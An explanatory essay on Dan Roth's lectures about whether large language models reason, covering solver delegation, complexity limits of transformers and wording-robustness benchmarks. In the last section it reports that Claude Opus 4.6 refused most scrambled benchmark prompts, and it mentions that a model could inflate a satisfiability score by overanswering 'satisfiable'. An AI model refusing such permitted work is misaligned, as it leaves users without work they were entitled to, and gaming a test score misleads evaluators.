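# Dan Roth's talks on whether large language models really reason

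## What has Dan Roth said in his talks, and how has it changed?

Dan Roth is a computer scientist who studies natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that deals with human language. He is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and Chief AI Scientist at the software company Oracle. Since 2024 he has lectured at universities and conferences on what he calls myths about reasoning in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He argues that such a model should interpret a problem and pass the parts that need exact inference to programs designed for it. The written record of the lectures consists mostly of titles and abstracts, but Roth reuses sentences from one abstract to the next, so changes in wording are easy to find.

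Roth earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1995 and received the John McCarthy Award, a prize for AI researchers in mid-career, in 2017. Until June 2024 he was a vice president and distinguished scientist at AWS AI, part of Amazon's cloud business. The University of Pennsylvania's *Dan Roth*, a short official biography, says he led the scientific work there behind the company's first generative AI products: the Titan models, the assistant Amazon Q, and Bedrock, a service for building applications on language models. He has since moved to Oracle. One Oracle product turns questions in plain English into database queries, and Sheng, Tadimalla and seven Oracle colleagues, including Roth, promote it on the company's blog. Both employers sell products of the kind he lectures about, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, although he was pairing learned models with solvers long before he held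 either job.

### Models, chains of thought and solvers

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To answer a question, the model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer. The model uses the steps it has already written to predict the next one, so it can build on earlier results, as a person does when working out a sum on paper.

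A reasoning model is an LLM trained further to write long chains of thought, usually by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1, in September 2024. Progress since then has been fast. The Quanta Magazine essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes how a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, but still treats it as unsettled whether "reasoning" is the right word.

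A solver is a different sort of program, which takes a problem in a formal language and finds or checks an answer by a fixed algorithm. For a hospital rota, a constraint solver takes the nurses, the shifts and rules such as "nobody works two nights running", and searches for an assignment that satisfies every rule. If it searches exhaustively, it can also establish that no such assignment exists. But it cannot take the ward manager's email explaining the rules as input, so someone has to translate them into the formal language first. Delegation, in the sense relevant to Roth's recent talks, means giving the translation to an LLM and the search to the solver.

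### Reasoning before the language models

In *It's Time for Reasoning (keynote)*, Roth (2021) addressed CLiC-it, the Italian conference on computational linguistics. The keynote takes up a single page of the proceedings, and its entry in the field's online archive has no abstract. The closest surviving text is the undated announcement of another lecture from his Amazon years, Argonne National Laboratory's *AI Distinguished Lecture*. Its abstract doesn't mention LLMs, so it probably predates the talks on myths. Roth's main example there was reasoning about time as people express it in language. The 2021 title may well be a pun on the same subject, though that is a guess.

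In the Argonne abstract, reasoning meant making decisions about language "that depend on multiple, interdependent, models". Suppose three models each predict the order of two events in a biography. The first puts a wedding before the birth of a child, the second puts the birth before a move abroad, and the third puts the move before the wedding. Each prediction may look plausible alone, but the three cannot all be true, and a system that handles them separately will not detect the contradiction.

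Roth's answer to this problem, developed over many years, is structured inference, which means choosing several interdependent answers together under stated constraints. His research page, *Dan Roth*, describes a framework that adds explicit constraints to statistical machine learning using integer linear programming, a standard technique for finding the best combination of whole-number values under given rules. The learned models score each possible answer, and the solver picks the highest-scoring combination that breaks no rule. Roth counts this among the foundations of neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbolic computation. His systems therefore used a solver to make the final choice well before anyone proposed attaching one to a chatbot.

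### 2024: the model as orchestrator

Roth gave "Reasoning Myths about Language Models: What is Next?" at Penn on 17 April 2024, while he was still at Amazon. The source is the full abstract in the University of Pennsylvania's *Reasoning Myths about Language Models* (2024). He opened it by complaining that computers had become so good at producing coherent language that many people no longer distinguished between generating language, understanding it, and reasoning about the world.

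None of his abstracts comes closer to naming a myth than that. Roth repeatedly uses the word in his titles, but the abstracts do not include a numbered list of myths or the examples he used on stage.

His main claim about the state of the art was that robust support for high-level decisions that depend on understanding language, including those where truthfulness matters, was "still beyond our capabilities". He gave three partial reasons. The tasks are sparse, so training data contain few examples of each. They often require grounding, which means connecting words to the things they refer to. They may also need new kinds of supervision signal, the information from which a model learns whether an answer was right or wrong.

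Roth had already used the phrase "still beyond our capabilities" in the Argonne National Laboratory abstract, in almost the same sentence and alongside the remarks on sparse tasks and supervision, so he did not form this judgment in response to ChatGPT and its rivals. In 2024 he added the points about truthfulness and grounding. He also proposed that the field focus on "LLMs as orchestrators" that coordinate other models, applications and services to carry out complex tasks. His own work in this area was on breaking tasks into parts and planning them.

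Roth repeated the talk often that year. His list of talks at the University of Pennsylvania includes versions at the University of Texas at Austin in April, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in May, two workshops in June and a conference on AI systems in October. By June the title had become "The Myths of Reasoning LLMs: Where Do We Go Next?" That was three months before o1 was released, so "reasoning LLMs" can hardly have meant the products now called reasoning models. The title more likely referred to the belief that LLMs reason at all. When he used the phrase again in 2025, it had also come to mean reasoning models, so audiences could take the talk as a comment on those models in particular.

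Only the titles are available for two of Roth's 2025 lectures. Rutgers University (2025) listed "On The Myths of Reasoning Language Models: What is Next?" for 4 February in its distinguished lecture series, without a description. That August, Roth gave a keynote in Toronto at KDD, a large annual conference on data mining, titled "On Reasoning LLMs: Myths, Merits, and How to Move Forward". Its entry in the proceedings, Roth (2025), *On Reasoning LLMs*, is one page long, and researchr (2025), an index of conference papers, lists it among the keynotes. A blog post about the keynote, Kim (2025), *On Reasoning LLMs*, has Roth's biography under the heading "Abstract". The word "Merits" was new in the KDD title, and Roth has kept it since.

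### From late 2025: difficulties that are "here to stay"

The next full abstract is for a lecture at Edinburgh on 19 November 2025. The announcement, the University of Edinburgh's *CDT in NLP Distinguished Lecture Series* (2025), also links to a recording. Roth kept the opening sentence about the blurred distinction almost word for word, adding "knowledge retrieval and use" to the things people confuse with fluent language. He rewrote the second sentence to say that supporting high-level decisions "reliably and consistently" is "still difficult for fundamental reasons". These reasons "range from computational complexity to data organization in the wild" and, he added in brackets, "are here to stay".

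Roth became milder about what machines can do and much firmer about why they fall short. What he had earlier called beyond our capabilities he described nineteen months later as difficult to do reliably, a change that fits the progress made in between. He had earlier blamed sparse data and missing supervision. More data and better training might remove those obstacles, and the companies that build LLMs have spent heavily on both. He later cited computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem demands of any computer. A larger training run does not make a problem easy if it is hard in that sense, so his later claim depends on a mathematical argument, whereas better engineering could have overturned his earlier forecast.

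Roth's remedy changed as well. In his 2025 University of Edinburgh abstract, he no longer used the word "orchestrators" and argued that developers should use LLMs for what they are good at and hand responsibility for decisions to "special purpose models and solvers". In 2024 he had the LLM managing the other components. The difference is easy to overstate, since an orchestrator also calls on outside programs, and a system that delegates still needs something to decide what to delegate and when. But responsibility for the final decision has shifted towards the arrangement Roth favoured in his work on structured inference. Only titles are available for the talks in between, so the change can be dated only to between April 2024 and November 2025.

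Roth spoke at Duke University on 26 February 2026. Duke Computer Science's announcement, *On Reasoning & Retrieving LLMs*, includes a full abstract and a livestream link, but no recording. The argument is the same as in Edinburgh, including the phrase "here to stay". Roth replaced a closing mention of neuro-symbolic methods with the hope that he and the audience would "collectively acknowledge some of the key GenAI myths", consider their causes and discuss what to do.

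Roth gave a longer account of his current position in a 2026 interview on *The Data Layer*, a podcast by the AI data company Appen. The available summary was written by Appen, so only the general positions can be credited to Roth. According to the summary, he uses "reasoning" only for problems whose answers a formal system can derive or prove, and he holds that an LLM alone cannot solve every class of such problems, but a larger system containing an LLM can. In that system, the LLM interprets the problem, translates it into a suitable form and hands parts of the computation to solvers. In 2024 he discussed planning as part of orchestration, and the summary now lists it among the tasks that may belong to the whole system rather than to the model.

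Appen also reports practical reasons for dividing a system up. Different tasks need different background information. Privacy rules may bar one component from accessing another's data. Putting everything into a single very long input does not necessarily give the best result, even if the model accepts it. Roth was also concerned about errors that users cannot notice. Someone who already knows the answer to a question will catch a mistake at once, but someone who receives a financial analysis compiled from several internal databases often cannot. He therefore thinks systems need checks while they are running, as well as tests before release. He expects model size to matter less in future, and reliability, cost and failure detection to matter more.

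### Why retrieval joined the title

Roth's Edinburgh lecture was titled "On Retrieving & Reasoning LLMs", and at Duke he reversed the order of "Retrieving" and "Reasoning". Retrieval means finding the documents or database entries relevant to a question and giving them to the model, which matters whenever the answer is not in its training text. Company records, medical files and private email will mostly stay out of that text, so even improved models will still need retrieval.

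According to Appen's summary, Roth begins his explanation of the difficulty with wording, because people phrase a question differently from the source that answers it. Company data are harder still because database columns have cryptic names, important facts sit inside figures and tables, the evidence for one answer is in several places, and sources contradict each other. His employer's product provides a workplace example. As Sheng and colleagues point out, "customer" in a company database might mean an account, the party that receives the bill or a subscriber to a service, and "region" might mean a sales territory or a shipping destination. To find out which product families earned the most booked revenue in North America last quarter, a program may have to combine four tables that the person asking could not name.

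One remedy Roth discusses is semantic enrichment. Before anyone asks a question, the system attaches descriptions, summaries and likely questions to the data, so that later searches can match against something closer to ordinary language. According to a separate Oracle post on the design, software works through the database in advance and records what each column means, its units, example values, other names for it and how tables connect. It also mines logs of past queries for the combinations analysts use. A language model can then look up what a column means instead of guessing from its name. Doing this work afresh for each question would make the system slower, more expensive and harder to make reliable.

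The Oracle product is also a clear example of delegation. The language software writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, but does not run it. A separate server checks the user's permissions and passes the query to the database, which computes the answer. Arithmetic errors are very unlikely, but the software can still mistranslate the question, for example by using the wrong sense of "customer", and the database will run the wrong query just as it would the right one.

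Roth uses "fundamental" for two different kinds of cause of difficulty. The limits from complexity theory are theorems, or conjectures that most specialists accept. Untidy data is a result of how organisations work, and it is permanent only in the sense that nobody expects companies to stop producing it. Enrichment is meant to reduce the harm it does.

The theme also has roots in research at Penn. The blog of Roth's laboratory, the Cognitive Computation Group, lists several of its papers from 2025. Siyi Liu and Roth surveyed how conflicting information arises in texts and in model output. Mohammadtaher Safarzadeh, Afshin Oroojlooyjadid and Roth tested whether systems that translate English questions into database queries can handle changes in wording alone. They started from the queries and generated differently worded questions with the same meaning. *MoNaCo*, a later paper from the group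 with Roth among its authors, provides test questions that require reasoning across dozens of documents.

These projects support Roth's account of the problem better than they support his proposed solution. Neither Oracle post reports a measurement of how much enrichment improves the answers. Among the laboratory's summer students, Rohit Khoja improved retrieval by linking passages of seven or eight sentences into a graph. Guy Kouchly tried something closer to enrichment. He had a GPT model write a fictional document for each document it was supposed to find, then used the fictional document as a prompt. Kouchly says in the Cognitive Computation Group's *Summer Interns, 2025!* that this did not yet improve the results. That is weak evidence against Roth's proposal, because the student project used a subset of one dataset and enriched the prompt rather than the stored data.

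## What does Roth mean by reasoning, and why would a language model alone fall short?

Roth has used "reasoning" in two senses. In the Argonne National Laboratory abstract from his Amazon years, he meant making decisions that depend on several interdependent models. By 2026, according to Appen's summary of his interview, he meant solving a problem whose answer one can derive or prove in a formal system. A formal system is a precise language with fixed rules for getting from one statement to the next, as in algebra or symbolic logic.

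The two senses overlap less than they seem to. In the example of the three models whose orderings of a wedding, a birth and a move abroad contradict one another, the whole task is reasoning in the earlier sense, including judging from a few vague sentences which event came first. Only the final step, deriving the contradiction, is reasoning in the later sense. A program can do that step with the rule that if A precedes B and B precedes C, then A precedes C. But no formal system can prove that "once they had settled in Lyon" refers to the move abroad and not to a later change of flat. Roth now treats that kind of judgement as interpretation, which he assigns to the LLM.

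A compositional question combines the answers to smaller ones, for example whether a composer was still alive when an opera house burned down. By the earlier definition, this is reasoning if separate models supply the composer's name, the date of death and the date of the fire, since a mistake about the name spoils the rest. By the later one, finding the facts is retrieval and only comparing the two dates is reasoning. Long multiplication is reasoning only by the later definition, because the rules of arithmetic determine each of its many steps but there are no separate judgements to reconcile.

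Logic puzzles fit both definitions fairly well. In the zebra puzzle, five neighbours have different nationalities, pets and so on, and the solver must combine clues from a list to work out who owns the zebra. The usual version has five attributes for each of five houses, which allows 120^5, or about 25 billion, arrangements. A January 2025 article in Quanta Magazine describes how Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues gave such problems to ChatGPT and similar models, which mostly failed. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

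Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. If a warehouse operator lists every action a crate-moving robot can take, with its preconditions and effects, a program can prove that a plan works. Planning of this kind is reasoning in the strict sense. Planning a family holiday mostly isn't, because nobody has written down what the family would count as a good holiday. It would still be reasoning under the earlier definition, because the choices of dates, place and budget depend on each other.

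*SAT-RL* (2026), a paper on training language models to use solvers, gives an exact form for problems of the strict kind. Each has a background theory (such as the arithmetic of whole numbers), variables, constraints on those variables, and a question. A solution gives every variable a value so that all the constraints hold. Some problems also have an objective, and the solver must then find the best solution. In one example, the question is how many pairs of positive whole numbers satisfy 2x + 3y = 25. The only solutions are (2, 7), (5, 5), (8, 3) and (11, 1), so the answer must be 4.

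This definition classifies problems but doesn't specify what a machine must do to count as reasoning about one. Roth seems to require more than a right answer. Appen reports that he distinguishes reasoning in the formal sense from producing a sequence of tokens that arrives at the right answer. For example, a student who guesses "4" has answered the question about the equation without deriving anything.

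In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) argues that the definitions of reasoning in language-processing research do not match the way language models learn and produce text. On this view, a model is a rule that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next token, and output that looks like reasoning reflects statistical regularities. That is a fair description of the mechanism, but it doesn't rule out reasoning, since a program that does long division also follows a rule from its current state to the next one. Only experiments can show which rule a given model has learned.

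### The argument from complexity

In the University of Edinburgh abstract, Roth names computational complexity as one of the "fundamental reasons" for difficulty but does not give the argument. The argument below is a reconstruction from published results, and Roth may argue the point differently in his talks.

Nearly all LLMs are transformers, a type of neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A network with 80 layers uses all 80 for each token, however hard the question is. A longer input makes each layer do more work in parallel, but it adds no further stages in which one result can build on another. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), a transformer that has to answer immediately can solve only problems in a small class called TC0, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can compute.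 Under standard conjectures, this class excludes even the simple problem of deciding whether any route leads from one point to another in a network of one-way streets.

A chain of thought loosens this limit, because the model gets another pass through its layers for every token it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal prove how much this helps by comparing the transformer with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. If a Turing machine can solve a problem in t(n) steps on inputs of length n, some transformer can solve it with t(n) intermediate tokens. Conversely, if a transformer can solve a problem with t(n) intermediate tokens, a Turing machine can solve it in about t(n)² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.

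The length of the chain therefore acts much like running time. If it grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little and still cannot solve the one-way-street problem. If it grows in proportion to the input, the model can simulate any finite-state machine, a device like a turnstile that moves between a fixed set of states. If it grows polynomially, for example as n² or n³ for an input of length n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those a computer can solve in polynomial time. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) still cites this result. It also cites Li and colleagues, who found that when a model's numbers have a fixed precision, written steps let a network with few layers solve serial problems that would otherwise take many layers.

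NP-hard problems probably lie outside P. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and a problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. Scheduling, constraint satisfaction and many forms of planning are NP-hard in their general versions. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most specialists believe none exists. If they are right, no transformer with a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve every instance of such a problem. This supports the position Appen attributes to Roth, that an LLM alone cannot solve every class of reasoning problem.

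Sikka and Sikka (2025) similarly argue in *Hallucination Stations* that LLMs can neither carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity nor verify the results. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem complicates the idea of a fixed limit, because when a model writes out a chain of thought before answering, the limit rises with the length of the chain.

An actual LLM may fall well short of what Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem allows. To show what transformers can do, they assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change in how the network normalises its numbers, although the upper bounds hold without those assumptions. They prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. They also expect that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would often be impractical.

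### Twenty meetings in five slots

Suppose an office has to fit 20 meetings into 5 time slots, and two meetings that share an attendee cannot take place at the same time. In the form *SAT-RL* uses, this problem has 20 variables, each with a value from 1 to 5, and a constraint for every pair of meetings that clash. There are 5^20 possible assignments, about 9.5 × 10^13. A computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 26 hours to check them all, and almost 30,000 years if there were 30 meetings.

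A constraint solver avoids most of this work by pruning. It places one meeting at a time and checks the constraints as it goes. If the budget and hiring meetings both need the finance director, and the solver has put both in slot 1, it can reject that placement immediately, because no arrangement of the other 18 meetings will fix the clash. That one check eliminates 5^18 assignments, about 3.8 trillion, and the solver moves the hiring meeting to slot 2. Most solvers also look ahead. When they place a meeting, they remove its slot from the options of every meeting that clashes with it, and they backtrack as soon as any meeting has no options left.

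Pruning can also prove that no timetable exists. Suppose six of the meetings need the finance director. If the solver starts with those six, it can place the first five in only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, each of which leaves no slot for the sixth. After at most 120 dead ends, it has shown that all 9.5 × 10^13 assignments fail, so the office must add a slot or excuse the finance director from a meeting.

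An LLM can follow the same procedure in its chain of thought, and by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem some transformer could do so perfectly, given enough tokens. But searching this way takes a lot of computation. A model with 50 billion parameters performs roughly 100 billion arithmetic operations for each token, whereas a solver needs only a handful to check one clash. Every abandoned attempt also stays in the model's input unless other software removes it, while a solver erases its abandoned attempts and reuses the memory.

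A language model can also make occasional mistakes during a long search. If it makes one error in every 10,000 steps on average, and the errors are independent, a 10,000-step search has about a 37% chance of being error-free. Reasoning models catch some of their own mistakes, so the real odds may be better, but the user has no guarantee.

Output length has been a practical obstacle for some models. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tests seven public reasoning models, with between 14 billion and 120 billion parameters, on satisfiability, the task of deciding whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. For each setting, the researchers generated ten formulas and worded each in six ways. Phi4-reasoning-plus often ran past the maximum output length even on formulas of moderate size, and so gave no usable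 answer. Because a model could also score deceptively well by answering "satisfiable" too often, the researchers required it to support that answer with an assignment that a program could check. The tested models are much weaker than today's best, so their failures are a poor guide to where a leading system would fail.

Anyone can confirm that a finished timetable for the 20 meetings works by checking at most 190 pairs of meetings. In general, there is no equally short way to check a claim that no working timetable exists, and exhaustive search is most valuable for claims of this kind.

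### Solvers face the same hardness

NP-hardness is a property of a problem, so it applies to every method of solving the problem. Unless P equals NP, a constraint solver also needs more than polynomial time on the worst scheduling problems, and so does any system that combines a solver with an LLM. NP-hardness alone therefore cannot explain why the combined system should succeed where the LLM fails.

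The solver adds exact search and a guarantee. A complete solver that finishes has either an assignment that satisfies every constraint or a proof that none exists, and if it runs out of time, it can report that it has no answer. An LLM that runs out of space to work through the problem may still produce a plausible timetable. Most real timetables are far from the worst case, which makes solvers useful in practice but also means an LLM may often get them right.

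Van den Broeck's (2025) comparison in *Symbolic Reasoning in the Age of Large Language Models* is less favorable to solvers. His slides describe symbolic reasoning as correct on all problems but limited in scope and intractable, and reasoning with transformers as tractable and unlimited in scope but correct only on many problems. The LLM stays tractable by not guaranteeing correctness, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

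Roth worked on this trade-off long before LLMs existed. In *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, Roth (1993) examined a method that estimates how likely a statement is, given what the system knows, by counting the assignments that satisfy a logical formula. He showed that even estimating this count is intractable for most of the restricted kinds of formula he studied. So an LLM does not avoid worst-case hardness merely by giving approximate answers.

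Roth's own solution was to use learning. Khardon and Roth (1994), in *Learning to Reason*, studied programs that acquire their knowledge by interacting with the world and then have to reason with it. They found an efficient algorithm for a class of logical languages that have no efficient reasoning algorithm when the knowledge is written as formulas. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning in Order to Reason* (1995), Roth developed the idea of storing satisfying assignments instead of rules. A hospital program built this way would keep a suitable list of valid rotas. To find out whether the rules ever allow Ana to work on a Sunday, it would search the list, which can be much quicker than deducing the answer from the rules.

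The thesis was about common-sense reasoning, which Roth described as the process people use to cope with everyday situations, a far looser definition than his 2026 one. The proofs do not carry over to LLMs, which learn and store knowledge differently. Still, they show that the way a system acquires and represents knowledge can make a hard reasoning task easy. Roth's own work therefore provides a good reason not to treat complexity as a problem specific to systems that learn.

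### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence that an LLM can do the hard searching itself comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis". Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed the result by computer in "Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

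Proving theorems is a clear case of reasoning by Roth's 2026 definition. Claude cannot have recalled the proof from its training text, because nobody had proved the conjecture before.

Roth could reply that a system succeeded, as he says systems can. Alpöge and Claude found the argument, and Lean checked it. Appen's summary lists formal verification among the abilities that may belong to the whole system rather than to the model. Without Lean, mathematicians would have had little reason to trust 17 million lines of proof.

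But the work was divided differently from how Roth recommends. In his scheme, the LLM translates the problem and a solver looks for the answer. A proof checker such as Lean only accepts or rejects steps, so Alpöge and Claude had to come up with them. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

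The complexity argument still holds, because it concerns families of problems that grow without limit, and a single theorem, however hard, is one instance. But worst-case hardness is now a weaker reason to leave the search to a solver. A mathematician working with an LLM proved the Riemann hypothesis, which no solver had done by exhaustive search. The guarantee did come from a separate program, as Roth would expect.

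Other researchers prefer to judge a model by its results. In Quanta's 2026 essay on AI reasoning, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI argues that the aim is to build models that solve important problems, and that discussing what they can do is more productive than explaining their successes away. This view is easy to accept for a proof in Lean, which anyone can check without knowing how the model reached it, but less satisfactory for a financial analysis that the reader cannot check. That reader has to judge from the model's past answers whether the next one will be right, and past success is a poor guide if the model relies on familiar wording and the next question is worded differently.

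## How can a test tell reasoning from memorised patterns?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Scores help rank models, but they don't show how a model reached its answers. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, point out that a high score can come from sound proofs, memorised solutions or cues in the wording. Benchmark questions leak into training text, so a model may already have seen the solutions.

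Researchers can learn more by changing a question in a way that should not affect the answer. Roth and seven co-authors published a test of this kind, *A Peek into Token Bias* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), in June 2024, two months after his talk on reasoning myths at Penn. Every model they tested predates o1, so the results are out of date, but researchers still build on the approach.

### Matched pairs

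Jiang and colleagues assume that a capable reasoner reaches the same conclusion when the wording of a problem changes but its logic doesn't. It can still make mistakes, but it should make them equally often with either wording. If rewording the problem shifts the errors in a predictable direction, the model has what they call token bias.

Many of the test problems are modelled on the Linda problem, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. People must decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. They tend to choose the second description, but it cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

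Since a model may have learned the answer to such a famous puzzle, the researchers generated new problems. They drew names, occupations and short stories from lists and had GPT-4 fill in details. They then changed chosen words to make a second version of each problem and gave both versions to the model. In the results, n12 is the number of pairs where the model got only the original right, and n21 is the number where it got only the changed version right. The researchers compared the two with McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results:

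z = (n21 − n12) / √(n21 + n12)

Suppose a model answers 200 pairs. It gets both versions right in 120 pairs and both wrong in 25. In another 40 it gets only the original right, and in the last 15 only the changed version. Its accuracy falls from 80% on the originals to 67.5% on the changed versions, and z = (15 − 40)/√55, or about −3.4. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a value that low about four times in 10,000. The formula omits the 145 pairs with matching results because they don't show which version is harder.

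### Six changes of wording

The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They used six kinds of prompt, which gave the model zero, one or three worked examples, with or without an instruction to think step by step. Each change of wording therefore had 54 tests, one for each combination of model and prompt. In each test, the null hypothesis is that the change makes no difference, and the researchers reject it if the result is too lopsided to attribute to chance. The counts of rejections below come from the full results in the paper's appendix.

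| Change | Pairs per test | Null hypothesis rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A tempting detail in the longer option becomes an irrelevant one | 400 | 51 of 54 tests |
| The worked example is about "Bob" instead of "Linda" | 500 | 16 of 18 |
| An ordinary name replaces a celebrity's | 100 | 19 of 54 |
| Synonyms replace "all" and "some" | 200 | 23 of 54 |
| Reputable sources appear in the argument | 200 | 36 of 54 |
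| The prompt includes a hint | 800 | 36 of 36 |

The tempting details had a large effect. In one problem about a man devoted to his cultural heritage, the longer option says that he works in law enforcement and takes part in cultural preservation. In the changed version, he learns the ukulele instead. Without worked examples, GPT-4o got only the changed version right in 360 of the 400 pairs, and only the original right in 5. With three worked examples and no instruction to think step by step, it was almost always right on both versions, and the effect disappeared.

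Changing "Linda" to "Bob" in the worked example also reduced accuracy sharply. Llama 3 70B answered 253 pairs correctly only with the Linda example and 18 only with the Bob example. But the appendix shows that much more than the name changed. Bob is a 29-year-old environmentalist with a different life story, and the correct option comes second instead of first. The experiment therefore shows that the famous example helps more than an unfamiliar one, but not that the name is the reason.

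The main text reports rejecting every null hypothesis for celebrity names, but the appendix contradicts this. Thirteen of the 19 rejections came from the 18 tests without worked examples. With only 100 pairs, the tests could also have missed a modest effect.

The researchers tested changes to "all" and "some" in syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one, the premises are that all roses are flowers and that some flowers fade quickly, and the conclusion is that some roses fade quickly. It is invalid because the flowers that fade quickly might not include any roses. The researchers name Llama 3 70B as the exception that coped with synonyms, but there were no rejections for Llama 3 8B or Claude 3 Sonnet either. Claude 3 Sonnet did better with the less familiar wording. When told to think step by step, it got only the changed version right in 20 pairs and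 only the original right in one. This is also sensitivity to wording, but the researchers were testing only for a decline.

They then attributed the premises to sources such as Bloomberg and MIT. They report rejecting about half of the null hypotheses in the main text, but the appendix lists two thirds as rejected. The reputable names made the answers worse in only 16 of the 36 rejections, all of them for GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. The answers improved in the other 20.

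The sample size for the hint tests is 200 pairs in the main text but 800 in two captions. Only 800 can be right, because one test has 589 pairs with differing results. These tests are also the least convincing evidence of token bias, because a hint is relevant to the problem. The stronger hint explains the conjunction fallacy and tells the model always to choose the option with a single event, which would help a person too.

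The researchers also used a well-known puzzle about finding the fastest three of 25 horses in as few races as possible, with at most five horses per race and no stopwatch. The answer is seven races: five heats, a race between the winners, and a last race between the five horses that could still be second or third. With bunnies in place of horses the answer is still seven, and with 36 animals in races of six it is eight. GPT-4 and Claude did significantly worse when the animals changed, whether or not the numbers changed too. However, the prompt printed in the paper is muddled, asking for the fastest three at the start and the top five at the end.

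### What a rejection means

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that a model is sensitive to wording and so, as Jiang and colleagues conclude, does not reason consistently. They also claim that models "primarily rely on token bias", but the results for some models don't support that. When the Bob example replaced the Linda example, Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell by 47 percentage points, but GPT-4o's fell by only 8 when it thought step by step. A model that keeps most of its correct answers may be reasoning about some problems and matching patterns on others.

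People are sensitive to wording too, as the Linda problem famously showed. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophical paper on claims about the minds of LLMs, points out that nobody takes the conjunction fallacy as evidence that humans can't judge combined probabilities. The usual explanation is that people rely on a different rule of thumb in certain contexts, and the same may be true of an LLM. Roth could answer that he wants the reliability of a solver, whose result doesn't depend on the names of the variables. That is a good reason to use a solver, but people aren't that reliable either.

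Passing the test also doesn't show that a model reasons. A program that picked its answers at random would pass, because it would do equally badly on both versions. When Llama 2 70B answered the syllogisms without worked examples, the two results matched in all 200 pairs, which would happen whether it got every answer right or every answer wrong.

### Has the effect shrunk?

The drop in accuracy from simple changes of names and words has shrunk a great deal in the strongest models. Hao and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,051 problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. They renamed the variables in four ways, some deliberately misleading, such as calling a volume "surfacearea". The most damaging of the four lowered the median model's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

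They also rewrote each problem so that the same plan of proof would work in a new setting, and the median loss was about 10 points. OpenAI's o3 fell from 51.5% to 38.6% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.4% to 63.5%. Hao and colleagues conclude that the main weakness of strong models is now carrying a plan over to a changed setting. Some of the loss may instead arise because a rewritten problem can be harder. In their example about the proportions of a buoy, the original answer is a short expression and the new one is the root of a cubic equation.

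Their results also show why it matters to count changes in both directions. When the variables were renamed, the median model failed 40% of the problems it had originally solved. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, so it must have solved almost as many that it had previously missed. Much of the switching was therefore noise. *Fragile Reasoning* (Han, Rizk and Santosh, 2026) changed names or number formats in 677 pairs of school mathematics problems but counted only the answers that went from right to wrong, which can make a merely erratic model look fragile.

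Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, altered the text more drastically. They applied 13 transformations, such as reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag, to problems from the AIME, an American competition for school students. For all but the simplest transformations, the prompt explained how to decode the text. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by around half for some reasoning models with downloadable weights. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the model refused to process most of the scrambled prompts. All the models did fairly well with substituted words, the change closest to the 2024 study. The big losses came from transformations that break words into separate characters, and these test decoding as much as reasoning.

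Language models still have trouble with disguised versions of famous problems. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested eight pairs of models, each with and without a chain of thought. The newest models no longer made the usual mistakes on classic tests of human bias and were nearly perfect on most well-known probability paradoxes. When the researchers gave the paradoxes a new story, performance fell by more than 20% on average. The models without a chain of thought did worst.

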